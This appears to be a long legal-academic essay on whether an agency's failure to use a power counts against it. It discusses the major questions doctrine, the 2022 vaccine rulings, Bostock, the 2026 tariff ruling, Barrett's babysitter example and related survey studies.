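The long delay is weak evidence that the Act did not cover pollution, since few officials before the 1960s were looking for a way to control it. But factories had poured waste into rivers throughout those decades, and the main change was greater public concern. A change in priorities explains non-use less completely than a new virus does, because officials who cared about clean water in 1920 could have tried the Act and apparently did not.

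The same check shows that a new problem explains past non-use better for some agencies than for others. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from suspending evictions during the pandemic. The CDC relied on a 1944 provision about preventing the spread of disease, and the majority observed that no earlier regulation under it had come close to the size or scope of the eviction ban. Deacon and Litman answer that the pandemic explains why. But influenza pandemics in 1957 and 1968 each killed about 100,000 Americans while the provision was in force, and officials did not use it to stop evictions. Those pandemics were arguably occasions to do so, although officials at the time may not have connected evictions with infection. A new problem better explains OSHA's past non-use, because its statute dates from 1970, after both pandemics.

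Some defenders of the Court's approach suspect that an agency that finds a new use for an old power is hiding its real purpose. The CDC, for example, might have wanted to prevent homelessness and used the virus as an excuse. Deacon and Litman reply that courts can already deal with false reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a plan to ask about citizenship in the census because evidence in the record showed that the officials responsible did not believe the explanation they had given. A general suspicion of new rules would also count against many rules that agencies made for the reasons they gave.

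### Novel statutes and novel rules

Judges had already treated a law's novelty as evidence that Congress lacked the power to pass it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order state and local officers to carry out a federal gun law. Justice Scalia wrote that if earlier Congresses had avoided "this highly attractive power", there was reason to believe that people thought it did not exist. Justice Frankfurter had drawn the same inference in *Bunte Brothers* about an agency's power under a statute. By 2010 the justices were calling the lack of historical precedent the "most telling indication" of a constitutional problem, and in 2022 they quoted that language against OSHA.

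Litman (2017), in *Debunking Antinovelty*, attacked the constitutional version of the argument. She considered whether a new federal statute violates the division of power between Washington and the states or among the branches of government, and set aside cases about individual rights. Her main point was that Congress leaves most of its powers unused most of the time. In the preceding thirty years it had passed between 1% and 7% of the bills introduced, and it would be strange to think it considered all the others unconstitutional.

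Congress also responds to changing conditions. In the late 1980s, state and local governments employed about 12% or 13% of the civilian workforce, whereas a century earlier governments of every kind had employed less than 1%. Early Congresses had little reason to ask whether a federal minimum wage should cover such workers. Litman also doubted that judges can tell which powers were attractive to early Congresses. Some framers, including Alexander Hamilton, had expected states to carry out federal law badly, so the power at issue in *Printz* may have been much less attractive than Scalia assumed.

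Litman considered whether novelty might matter more when Congress adopts a new method of regulation than when it enters a new field. New facts explain why Congress did not regulate the internet in 1800, but they less obviously explain why it would need an unfamiliar kind of law. She answered that new fields often require new methods. Import duties were a sensible way to regulate salt and sugar but would do little for the safety of driverless cars. The two categories also overlap. When Congress required people to buy health insurance, it was either using a new method or regulating a new group, people who had stayed out of the market.

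The distinction is useful in *West Virginia*, where the EPA used a comparatively new method in an old field. The agency had to show that carbon dioxide made the older methods inadequate, a narrower claim that a court can test against the evidence.

Litman's argument about changed facts applies fully to agencies, but her argument about the difficulty of passing laws applies only in part. Deacon and Litman concede that agencies can act more easily than Congress, though they rightly add that the process is still slow. An agency's non-use of a power is therefore somewhat better evidence that it lacks the power than a legislature's non-use would be. Courts also presume that an act of Congress is constitutional, while an agency has to show that a statute gives it the power it claims. Part of Litman's case also rests on the framers' intent that the Constitution last for ages. Some statutes have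 a similar purpose, but a court has to establish that from the statute.

### What a penalty on first uses rewards

Litman notes that every law is new the first time a legislature passes it. Every power that an agency now uses routinely also had a first use, and a court that always counted novelty against the agency would have objected to it. In practice, courts let agencies do new things soon after a statute is passed but become suspicious of novelty later.

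Deacon and Litman say that treating long non-use as evidence against a power creates a "use it or lose it" rule. They object that nobody knows how soon an agency must act, or how many rules it must issue, to keep a power. They add that an agency's early choices may reflect the problems of the time. They imagine an EPA that begins in the 1970s with visible pollution that quickly makes people ill. Scientists later identify other harmful pollutants, but the agency may use only the methods it developed for smoke. That limit comes from the first officials' choice of where to start, and Congress never voted for it.

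Defenders of this kind of evidence can reply that courts have long respected the first officials' readings of a statute because those officials often knew it best. This supports giving weight to what the officials thought the statute meant, which their choice of what to regulate first may not show. An official who regulates smoke first because people are complaining about it has not decided that the statute covers nothing else.

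Roberts's test favors agencies that were bold early on over those that showed restraint. Suppose two harbor agencies have the same statute. One closes its port unnecessarily in the first storm to establish that it can. The other asks shipowners to stay in the harbor voluntarily, and for thirty years they do. When a worse storm comes and some owners refuse, the second agency has no precedent for ordering them to stay. Its restraint, which most people would consider good government, now counts against it. OSHA was in a similar position in 2021. The government told the Supreme Court that the agency had required vaccination or testing only after concluding that the measures employers had taken were not working.

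If courts treat long non-use as evidence that an agency lacks a power, a new agency has a reason to use each of its powers once as soon as possible. There is no evidence that agencies do this, but early claims would have one advantage, because opponents could challenge them while the legislators who wrote the statute were still in office. The rule is harder to justify as a way of influencing agencies under old statutes, because the officials who ran the EPA and OSHA in the 1970s could not have known that later courts would judge the agencies' powers by what they did in those years.

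### Two vaccine rulings on one day

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on vaccination requirements from two federal agencies. Both agencies were responding to the same virus, and neither had issued a rule quite like this before. The justices had little time because they were deciding whether the rules could take effect during the litigation, but they gave a view on each agency's power.

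| | *NFIB v. OSHA* | *Biden v. Missouri* |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | OSHA | Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programs |
| Rule | Employers with at least 100 workers must require vaccination or weekly tests | Hospitals and other facilities that receive money from those programs must have their staff vaccinated |
| People covered | 84 million | About 10 million |
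| Statute | Allows emergency standards against grave dangers, including "new hazards" | Allows rules for the "health and safety" of patients |
| Result | Against the agency, 6–3 | For the agency, 5–4 |

In the OSHA case, the majority found it "telling" that the agency had never issued such a broad public health rule "in its half century of existence". In the other case, the majority accepted that the new rule went further than earlier ones, but excused the Secretary of Health and Human Services because he had never faced an infection problem of that scale. OSHA had the same excuse. As Deacon and Litman observe, nothing like COVID-19 had happened since Congress passed OSHA's statute, and the statute itself mentions new hazards.

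Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Three justices would have allowed both rules and four would have blocked both, so the agencies' histories did not lead seven of the nine to different results.

The best explanation for the difference is how closely each rule matched the agency's normal work. The health department already required hospitals to control infections, and a vaccination rule for their staff was a stricter version of that requirement. The majority in the OSHA case thought OSHA's job was to deal with dangers that come from work, whereas people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sports events. It would have allowed a narrower rule for places where the job itself creates a special risk, such as laboratories that study the virus. OSHA's 1991 hepatitis B rule fits this distinction because it requires employers to offer the vaccine to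 workers who may come into contact with blood on the job.

This is very close to the test that Kagan later used in *West Virginia*. She still dissented in the OSHA case, with Breyer and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, because they disagreed with the majority about the limits of the agency's job. They noted that OSHA has long regulated fire and faulty wiring, which are also dangers outside work. People whose employer requires them to share a room for eight hours a day face a danger at work, even if they might also catch the virus on a bus.

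The statutes explain the difference less well. Deacon and Litman show that the health department's statute did not expressly mention health and safety for some types of facility, and the majority read those words in from neighboring sections. Several sections listed examples of the requirements the Secretary could impose. In the eviction case, the justices had used a similar list, which mentioned fumigation and disinfection, to narrow the CDC's power, but they did not use the lists this way in the hospital case. In a footnote, Deacon and Litman quote another law professor, Mila Sohoni, who thought a purely textual approach would have led to the opposite result in both vaccine cases.

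The OSHA rule also covered about eight times as many people as the hospital rule, and it was a direct order to employers rather than a condition on federal money. Both differences are reasonable grounds for caution, but neither depends on what the agency did in the past.

OSHA's half century without such a rule therefore added little to the argument. The agency would have lost anyway if the virus was outside its field, and if the virus was inside it, the arrival of a pandemic explains why there was no earlier rule. The majority had reached its conclusion about OSHA's field on other grounds and used the lack of earlier rules to support it.

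Deacon and Litman suspect that politics also plays a part, arguing that judges are more likely to see a policy as major if the party that appointed them opposes it. They contrast the OSHA ruling with a 2020 case in which the Republican appointees found broad statutory wording enough to let the Trump administration exempt employers from covering contraception. The 2026 tariff ruling weakens this charge, since Roberts and two other Republican appointees applied the major questions doctrine against a Republican president. The underlying problem remains that judges have a good deal of freedom, because they can treat the same absence of precedent as evidence against a power or excuse it.

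### A new reading of an old right

The justices had been much more willing to accept an unexpected use of an old statute in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against a worker "because of" sex. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protects gay and transgender workers. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has treated him differently because of his sex.

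For the Act's first fifty years, hardly anyone read it as covering sexual orientation. Until 2017, every federal appeals court that considered the question had decided that it did not. The agency that helps enforce the Act had taken the same view until 2015. This record was worse for the employees than non-use, since judges and officials had considered and rejected their reading. Gorsuch nevertheless held that the Act's words were clear, and that a law can apply in ways its drafters did not imagine. He also gave no weight to later bills that had failed in Congress. Kagan cited that passage two years later, when Gorsuch defended counting failed bills against the EPA.

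Several reasons support treating a statute like this one differently from a grant of power to an agency. The Act gives each worker a right, which she should not lose because other workers did not claim it or because courts rejected their claims. Workers' silence is also weaker evidence against the right, because for many years a gay worker who sued his employer risked revealing that he was gay and, under existing precedent, could expect to lose. Finally, a worker who wins gets a ruling on what the Act has always meant, while an agency that wins may gain discretion to choose among many policies and to change its choice after the next election. There is therefore more reason to worry that the agency's officials have talked themselves into their reading.

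In one respect, however, private rights raise the greater difficulty. After *Bostock*, an employer that had followed the decisions of every appeals court could owe damages for past conduct, while the Clean Power Plan applied only to the future. If the objection to new readings of old statutes is that they surprise people, it applies more strongly to *Bostock* than to the plan.

*Bostock* therefore gives the critics limited support. It confirms what *du Pont* had already shown, that decades of contrary practice cannot defeat words that a court finds clear. It leaves open how much weight practice should carry when the words are doubtful or when they grant power to officials. Gorsuch could sign both opinions without contradicting himself because his "warning sign" in *West Virginia* concerned agencies. The case he cited there for applying old statutes to unforeseen situations was a lawsuit between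 two companies under an anti-racketeering law.

### Can the legislature keep its statutes up to date?

Defenders of the Court's approach answer that a new problem is a reason for a new law. If Congress wants OSHA to require vaccinations, it can say so. Gorsuch wrote that the slowness of Congress does not entitle agencies to use regulations "as substitutes for laws". Congress did update the law on water pollution two years after Nixon's order, when it replaced his makeshift permit system with the Clean Water Act, which was far more thorough than any system officials could have based on a ban on refuse.

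The defenders can also point out that a mistaken ruling against an agency is easier for Congress to correct than a mistaken ruling for it. The president usually supports what his agencies do, so he will probably sign a bill that restores a wrongly blocked rule and veto one that overturns a wrongly allowed rule.

Deacon and Litman think the possibility of amendment is mostly hypothetical. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a proposal can fail even if most legislators and voters support it. They add that the Senate gives small states extra weight, which currently makes it harder for Democrats than for Republicans to win control of Congress, so a rule that sends disputes back to Congress affects the two parties unequally. Congress may also act too slowly. It took nine years to give the FDA the power over tobacco that the Court had denied it, and a similar delay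 would make a vaccination rule useless in a pandemic.

It is also hard to draft a statute that would satisfy the Court. Congress could try to list every measure an agency might need, but it would probably omit the one that turns out to work. The list could then weaken the agency's claim to that measure, since courts often infer that a legislature that names some measures means to exclude others, or that general words at the end of a list cover only similar things. A short, broad grant avoids this problem but may not be clear enough for a major question. Deacon and Litman conclude that the Court has turned the usual reasons for delegating, expertise and flexibility, into reasons for reading delegations narrowly.

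That is a strong objection for problems that no legislator could have foreseen, but a weaker one for problems that Congress has known about for decades, as it had known about climate change by 2015. Less than two months after the *West Virginia* ruling, Congress passed a large climate law, which showed that it could still act. But it used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster and is limited to tax and spending measures. Congress could use that procedure to subsidize wind and solar power, but probably not to give the EPA the regulatory power that the Court had just denied it.

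## Is novelty a clue to meaning or a ground for demanding clearer words?

When an agency first claims a power under an old statute, a court can treat the novelty as a clue to the statute's meaning, to be weighed with the text and other evidence, or as a reason to demand clearer words than it normally would. Judges often do both at once, and the agency usually loses either way, so it is hard to tell which use of novelty decided the case. The two uses are easier to distinguish in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 20, 2026, because Chief Justice Roberts put them in separate parts of his opinion, which different groups of justices joined.

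### The same fact in two parts of one opinion

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. To impose tariffs in response, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. He put tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, raising one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 125% in about a week. Several small businesses and 12 states sued.

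The reasoning shared by the six justices in the majority is mostly about the statute's words. Roberts wrote that "regulate" does not usually include taxing, and the government could not name any statute in which it does. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the Act partly unconstitutional. In one sentence about history, Roberts added that no president had ever found this power in IEEPA, which he called "strong evidence that it does not exist", citing *Bunte Brothers*.

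Roberts had used that fact in an earlier part of the opinion, which only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. There he combined it with the size of the claimed power. The government had pointed to projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. He concluded that the president had to show "clear congressional authorization".

That demand had more support than its three votes suggest. The dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, also accepted that the president needed clear authorization, but they thought IEEPA provided it. According to Gorsuch, they also considered whether the power was new, and they thought President Nixon's 1971 tariffs showed that it was not. Six of the nine justices therefore accepted some version of the demand. But lower courts have to follow reasoning that a majority joined, and here a majority joined only the passage that treats non-use as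 evidence. They must still look to *West Virginia v. EPA* for the demand for clear authorization.

The history was unusually good evidence because, in the terms of the harbor example, there were many occasions for use. Justice Kagan counted eight presidents who had the chance to use IEEPA for tariffs between 1977 and 2024, and noted that nobody had suggested any of them even considered it. Gorsuch observed that none had used it to impose even a 1% duty on one product from one country. Yet presidents have used the Act often, issuing about four or five executive orders a year under it since 1990. Trump's own order described the trade deficits as "persistent", so earlier presidents had faced the same problem.

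### When the choice changes the result

Whether novelty is a clue to meaning or a ground for demanding clearer words made no difference in the tariff case, because all six justices in the majority thought the words of IEEPA did not authorize the tariffs anyway. The distinction matters when the text slightly favors the power and the history counts slightly against it.

Suppose the harbor agency's statute makes it 60% likely that the agency may close the port, but the agency has never done so, even in four serious storms. If, as before, an agency with the power would close the port in one serious storm out of twenty, the lack of a closure in those four storms lowers the probability only from 60% to 55%. A court that treats the history as a clue should rule for the agency, because it probably still has the power. Now suppose another court regards closing a port as a major step and demands clear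 words for any major power that is new. If "clear" means at least 80% confidence, the agency loses there because 55% is too low.

The table shows what happens when the text is stronger or weaker.

| Probability from the text alone | After four storms | If novelty is only a clue | If novelty raises the standard to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | Agency loses | Agency loses |
| 52% | 47% | Agency loses | Agency loses |
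| 60% | 55% | Agency wins | Agency loses |
| 75% | 71% | Agency wins | Agency loses |
| 95% | 94% | Agency wins | Agency wins |

If a court treats the four storms as a clue to meaning, they change the result only when the text is almost evenly balanced, as in the 52% row. If it treats them as a reason for a higher standard, an agency with a fairly good textual argument also loses. The higher standard is the same after four storms as after four hundred, because it depends on whether the power is new, not on how much the earlier non-use proves. A very weak history can therefore determine the result.

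A court can also count the history twice. Suppose the text alone makes the power 82% likely, which meets the 80% standard. If the court raises the standard because the power is new and also lowers its estimate to 79% for the same reason, the agency loses. Roberts used the lack of earlier tariffs to help show that the president needed clear authorization, and he mentioned it again at the end when he explained why IEEPA fell short. Counting the history twice did no harm there because the text was weak, but it could change the result in a closer case.

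A court can legitimately use the history both as evidence of what the statute means and as a reason to demand clearer words only if that demand has a justification of its own. In his concurring opinion, Gorsuch based the justification on the presidential veto, which makes it hard for Congress to take back a power that a president has won in court. The government conceded that the power Trump claimed would let a future president put tariffs on gasoline-powered cars in response to climate change, and Gorsuch asked what president would willingly give up such a power.

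The difficulty Congress has in recovering a power is a reason to be careful with large powers, whether or not they are new. If presidents had been imposing tariffs under IEEPA since 1977, Congress would have found it just as hard to recover the power. Novelty matters to Gorsuch's argument in a more limited way, because a court that rejects a newly claimed power disturbs fewer existing arrangements than one that ends an old practice. That affects how much harm a mistaken ruling would do, but it is not evidence of what Congress enacted.

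### Is Kagan applying the doctrine under another name?

Kagan's best argument that ordinary interpretation was enough to defeat the tariffs is based on the other actions listed in the same provision of IEEPA. The provision has nine verbs, such as "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of transaction, such as "transfer" and "importation", which combine to make 99 possible actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so it would be odd if "regulate importation" did.

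Kagan then compared IEEPA with the laws in which Congress has expressly let presidents impose tariffs. Those laws use words like "duty" or "surcharge" and always set limits, such as a maximum rate of 15%, a maximum period of 150 days or a requirement to hold hearings first. If IEEPA also allowed tariffs, a president could avoid all of these limits by declaring an emergency. She mentioned presidents' non-use of IEEPA for tariffs last, as confirmation that they had understood the statutes the same way.

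Gorsuch replied that Kagan's reasoning "looks remarkably like the major questions doctrine". She had called the claimed power "unparalleled", which he took to mean extraordinary, and had pointed out that no earlier president had claimed it, which made it unheralded. She had also relied on common sense about how Congress delegates, which he thought was another name for the separation of powers.

Gorsuch contrasted her opinion with her earlier dissents in the cases about vaccination, evictions and power plants, where she had written or joined opinions that read broad words broadly. "Regulate" is as broad as any of those words. IEEPA is also a major emergency law, and it gives its powers to the president, whose expertise in foreign trade is hard to deny. It even allows him to prohibit imports entirely, which is harsher than a tariff. Gorsuch invited the doctrine's critics to reconsider it.

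Kagan answered him in a footnote that she was not a convert. She said she was using the same method as in her dissents, and that it would sometimes favor officials and sometimes not, because Congress delegates in many different ways.

Gorsuch is right that Kagan considered many of the facts that the doctrine makes relevant. But the doctrine also requires a court to rule against the executive unless the authorization is clear. To show that Kagan applied it, Gorsuch would need a case in which she thought the better reading favored an agency and still ruled against the agency. Here she thought the better reading was against the president. Kagan joined the passage that cites *Bunte Brothers* for the value of non-use as evidence, while Gorsuch cites the same case for Justice Frankfurter's separate demand for a clearer mandate from Congress.

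The comparison with the vaccination case is a bigger problem for Kagan. In 2022 she gave little weight to OSHA's half century without a comparable rule, but in 2026 she thought 49 years without an IEEPA tariff helped confirm her view. The best defense of the difference is that the pandemic was new, while presidents had faced trade deficits for decades. A judge can consistently give non-use different weights in the two cases if she explains that there were more occasions to use the power in one than in the other. Kagan did not discuss the difference, and dismissed the comparison as an old debate about other statutes.

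### Barrett and the babysitter

Barrett joined all of Roberts's opinion, including its demand for clear authorization, but she does not regard the major questions doctrine as a special rule. She explained why in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when the Court blocked a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. In her view, a reader understands a statute's words in context, which includes common sense, legal conventions and the Constitution. Since the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the most important policy decisions itself.

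Barrett's example was a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. The children presumably have fun, so the trip fits the parent's words. Barrett thought most people would still say the babysitter had gone beyond the instruction, and would need no special rule to conclude this.

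Gorsuch answered in 2026 that the example works only because the babysitter is using someone else's authority. If one parent left the children with the other and said the same thing, the trip might well be fine. Since the words are the same, he concluded that the limit must come from an outside norm that agents need clear permission to do anything extraordinary. He added that people might also judge the babysitter differently in a community that raises children collectively, such as a kibbutz.

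Gorsuch found the same norm in old cases about private agents. An English court held in 1841 that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owner's credit, even in an emergency, because this was not the usual way to run a mine. In 1870 a Missouri court held that authority to sell casks of whiskey did not include authority to guarantee the buyer against their seizure. In these cases "usual" meant what mine managers or whiskey sellers generally did, rather than what a particular manager had done before. A court can seldom judge an agency by what similar agencies do, because an agency is often the only one of its kind. The court may use the agency's own past instead, but that past depends much more on accident than the custom of a whole trade does.

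The example of the two parents shows that the relationship matters, but it does not settle whether the limit is part of the instruction's meaning or added to it, because people also use relationships to understand what others mean. "Help yourself to anything in the kitchen" means something different to a houseguest than to a plumber, and neither needs a legal norm to see that. In a similar reply, Barrett accepted that the cases about agents may reveal a convention that readers bring to a statute, but she denied that they allow a judge to reject the most natural reading.

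The harbor example helps show how the justices differ. Gorsuch raises the standard the agency must meet. Barrett keeps the standard the same but starts from a lower estimate, because she thinks a reasonable reader would doubt that the legislature had left such an important decision to an agency. Kagan also considers how Congress normally delegates, but she relies mainly on the particular statute and neighboring statutes. If Barrett's doubt lowers the estimate in the 60% case to 45% before the court considers any storms, she and Gorsuch will both rule against the agency. They will disagree when the text and context together still favor the agency.

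Gorsuch complained that Barrett's approach moves back and forth between a clear-statement rule and nothing at all. He is partly right, because she has never said how much doubt a reasonable reader should feel. He also argued that common sense cannot explain several earlier rulings. Nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug, for instance, yet the FDA lost. Barrett replied that she had never claimed common sense alone explained every case, and that she and Gorsuch might disagree only about how clear Congress must be. She thinks less obvious clues can be enough, while she understands him to require precise words every time.

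On Barrett's view, an agency's past would be part of the context. Her 2023 opinion mentions the "prior dealings" of a principal and an agent among the things that help show what an instruction authorizes. If the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before and the parent had paid without complaint, the instruction would naturally cover another one. The trip would seem further outside the instruction if the babysitter had come every weekend for three years and never spent more than the price of a pizza. In both cases the past affects what the parent can reasonably be taken to mean, without any need to raise the standard of proof.

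### What people say about the babysitter

Barrett's argument depends partly on how ordinary people understand instructions, which researchers can test. In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) put her example to about 500 US residents recruited online and analyzed 475 responses. Participants read that a parent had hired a babysitter for two days and one night, handed over a credit card and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant then read one of five randomly assigned versions of what the babysitter did, decided whether it followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the babysitter's response was from 1 to 7. The researchers later repeated the questions with another 445 people.

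| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction, first study | Same question, second study | Average reasonableness, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie to watch together | 0% | 0% | 6.8 |
| Played card games with the children and did not use the card | 49% | 30% | 5.8 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.7 |
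| Used the card only to rent a movie that the children did not watch | at least 85% | 81% | 3.3 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 3.1 |

Only 8% thought the amusement park trip violated the instruction. Participants rated the trip as much less reasonable than pizza and a movie, and the alligator as less reasonable still, but they distinguished between following an instruction in a questionable way and violating it. They were also more likely to object when the babysitter did too little with the card than too much. Tobia and colleagues concluded that people read general grants of authority broadly, the opposite of what Barrett had assumed.

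Some defenders of the doctrine objected that only parents' opinions should count. In the second study, 7% of parents and 10% of people who had hired a babysitter thought the trip violated the instruction, so counting only either group would have made almost no difference. Ilan Wurman, a law professor who defends the doctrine, objected that the question invited a literal answer, so the researchers added two more. Asked whether the instruction had authorized the trip, 85% said yes, but only 57% said that an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it.

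That last figure is the best one for Barrett, because her argument is about how a reasonable reader would understand the words. A majority still disagreed with her, but 43% is a large minority, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on the question asked. Participants may also have been more lenient because the parent expressly told the babysitter to use the card and every version of the story ended by saying that the children had fun.

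The first group of studies also tested Wurman's own argument that a text becomes less clear when more depends on it. He relied on a well-known example from philosophy, in which a man named Bob says he knows his bank will be open on Saturday. The researchers told some participants that little depended on this and others that Bob would be in serious trouble if he was wrong. Among the 469 people whose answers they analyzed, 95% of those in the low-stakes group agreed that Bob knew, compared with 86% in the high-stakes group. Each participant then read one of four versions of the bank's posted rule about its opening hours, and the stakes had no effect on whether they found it clear.

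These results weaken the claim that people automatically exclude large or surprising actions from a general instruction. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy who has made that claim in defense of the doctrine nevertheless called the article important. The results do not affect Gorsuch's position, because he defends the demand for clear words as a way to protect Congress, not as a reflection of ordinary speech. He had complained that Barrett offered no evidence of what people expect from delegations. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that such a constitutional justification might succeed, but they doubt it would satisfy judges who want to follow the ordinary meaning of the text.

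The experiments did not test novelty. They varied the size of the babysitter's action and how much depended on the bank's hours, but no version mentioned what the babysitter had done on earlier weekends. A participant who thought the trip was allowed might have answered differently after reading that the same babysitter had received the same instruction a hundred times and had always stayed at home. To test this, researchers would have to keep the action the same and vary the history. They would also have to vary the reason the babysitter had stayed at home, since rain on all those weekends would explain why the babysitter had never gone to an amusement park.

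Even a good experiment of that kind would not settle how much weight non-use deserves as evidence, because Frankfurter's inference in *Bunte Brothers* was about officials, who may know things about their statute that an ordinary reader does not. Similarly, if a family's regular babysitter has never thought she could take the children away for the night, her view is evidence of what the parents meant, regardless of how 475 strangers would read the same words.

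## Deciding whether a power has been used before

Before a court counts a power's novelty against an agency, whether as a clue to the statute's meaning or as a reason to demand clearer words, it has to decide whether the power is new. The answer depends on how the court describes the power. Suppose the harbor agency ordered the ferries to stay at their docks during one of its 25 storms. The disputed power could accurately be described as "closing the port", which the agency has never done, or as "keeping vessels where they are during a storm", which it has.

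Whether a court counts an earlier action as a use of the power can change the result. In the version of the harbor example where an agency without the power sometimes oversteps, the chance that the power exists was about 31% after 25 storms without any use. If the court counts the ferry order as a use, the chance rises to about 54%, and a court that treats history only as evidence should rule for the agency.

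### Nixon's import surcharge

The justices in the tariff case disagreed about an import surcharge from 1971. President Nixon announced the 10% surcharge on most imports on August 15 of that year, and his proclamation cited tariff laws from 1930 and 1962. When the surcharge was challenged in court, the government also relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA), which since 1941 had let presidents "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a war or national emergency. A specialized appeals court upheld the surcharge on that ground in *Yoshida* in 1975, and the losing side did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. Two years later, Congress limited TWEA to wartime and put the same words into IEEPA for peacetime emergencies.

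Described narrowly, the disputed power was the power to impose a tariff under IEEPA. Chief Justice Roberts used this description when he wrote for six justices of the Supreme Court that no president had ever found the power "in IEEPA". Nixon's tariff doesn't count under this description because he acted under a different statute. Described more broadly, it was the power to impose a tariff under the words "regulate importation". Nixon had used that power, a court had approved, and Congress had then enacted the words again.

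Justice Kavanaugh, who preferred the second description in his dissent, also offered a third, which was charging for imports under general words about imports. In 1975 President Ford put fees on imported oil under a provision of the 1962 law that let him "adjust the imports" of a product but did not mention tariffs or duties. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fees a year later. Under this description, presidents had used the power twice in the six years before IEEPA. Roberts answered that the 1962 law mentions duties in a neighboring subsection and lets the president take whatever action he thinks necessary, while IEEPA does neither.

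Roberts, writing for himself and two colleagues, also argued that the Nixon episode was weak evidence that the power had been used before, because Nixon had relied on TWEA only as an after-the-fact defense in a lawsuit. The surcharge lasted less than five months and stayed within rates that Congress had already authorized, and exceptions lowered its effective rate to 4.8%. All six justices in the majority agreed that "a single, expressly limited opinion" from a specialized appeals court could not have given the words a settled meaning. Justice Gorsuch added that the Nixon episode was the only such use in the 85 years since Congress had put the words into TWEA.

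Kavanaugh disputed most of this. The surcharge covered nearly all imports and had no end date, and Nixon lifted it only because trading partners had agreed to negotiate. According to Kavanaugh, the proclamation left out TWEA for diplomatic reasons, since a law about trading with the enemy would have been an awkward basis for charging allies. Gorsuch replied that Nixon had at first rejected relying on TWEA. If so, the episode is weak evidence of what the president believed in August 1971, because government lawyers defending a lawsuit will cite any statute that might help. In *Bunte Brothers*, Justice Frankfurter likewise gave little weight to an argument that the FTC's counsel had made in court in 1921.

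The two sides were partly trying to prove different things. Kavanaugh took "unheralded" to mean that nobody would have foreseen the power when Congress passed the statute, so it hardly matters for his argument when Nixon's lawyers thought of TWEA. By 1977 the surcharge and the *Yoshida* ruling were public, and a House committee mentioned both in its report on the bill that became IEEPA. The report does not entirely help him, because the committee also complained that presidents had turned TWEA into something quite different from what Congress had envisaged in 1917. But the episode is decent evidence of how an informed reader would have understood IEEPA's words.

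Roberts was more interested in what presidents did after 1977, and there Nixon's surcharge may even hurt the government. A court had already accepted the argument for an emergency tariff, so later presidents did not have to invent it, which makes it more surprising that they did not use the power.

Kavanaugh explained the non-use by arguing that recent presidents had seldom had occasion to declare an emergency in which tariffs would help. He added that Congress had not designed IEEPA as "a use-it-or-lose-it source of emergency authority". The first point is a better reply to the majority. The second does not answer the majority's argument, which was that presidents never had the power, not that they had lost it.

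That reply also shows that a court has to decide what counts as an occasion for using the power, as well as what counts as a use. Gorsuch counted every IEEPA order as evidence that presidents use the statute often, but only tariffs as uses of the power. Many of those orders dealt with matters like terrorism or the diamond trade of rebels in Sierra Leone, for which a tariff would have been a strange response. Kavanaugh instead counted uses broadly and occasions narrowly. In the simplest version of the harbor example, 25 storms without a closure lowered the probability that the power exists to 22%. If only five of those storms were bad enough for anyone to consider closing the port, the probability falls only to 44%.

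A fair count would compare the tariffs imposed under the statute in question with the occasions on which a president might sensibly have wanted to impose one. There were quite a few such occasions. Roberts noted that presidents had used other statutes to put tariffs on products from car tires to washing machines.

### The mercury rule

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the government relied on a 2005 mercury rule that the EPA had issued under the same section of the Clean Air Act as the 2015 Clean Power Plan. The mercury rule capped emissions and let power plants trade allowances. If the disputed power is the power to limit pollution from power plants through a trading system, the EPA had used it ten years earlier.

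The majority described the power more narrowly, as setting a limit by assuming that production will move from dirtier plants to cleaner ones. The EPA had calculated its 2005 mercury cap from what plants could achieve with equipment they could install nationwide. No equipment would have let an existing coal plant meet the limits in the 2015 Clean Power Plan. In the majority's view, trading under the mercury rule was only a way for plants to comply, while the Clean Power Plan used the shift away from coal to decide how strict the limit should be.

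That is a real difference, because the statute tells the EPA how to calculate a limit and generally leaves plants free to meet it as they like. But if Justice Kagan was right that the chance to shift generation had let the EPA set a stricter mercury cap, then shifting affected the calculation in that rule too. The mercury rule would then be a modest precedent for the plan, but not for a limit that depended mostly on shifting.

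The EPA weakened its own case by promoting the plan as new. It called the plan a "broader, forward-thinking approach" and described the methods it had chosen before, including add-on controls and fuel-switching, as "more traditional". Roberts quoted these phrases against it in the Supreme Court's opinion. But the fuel-switching example also creates a problem for Roberts. On his account, an owner who converts a coal plant to gas is using a traditional method, while an owner who runs her coal plant less and her gas plant more is doing something unprecedented, even though both replace coal with gas. His description of the plan as new therefore assumes that the individual plant is the right unit of comparison, a question about section 111 that he left open.

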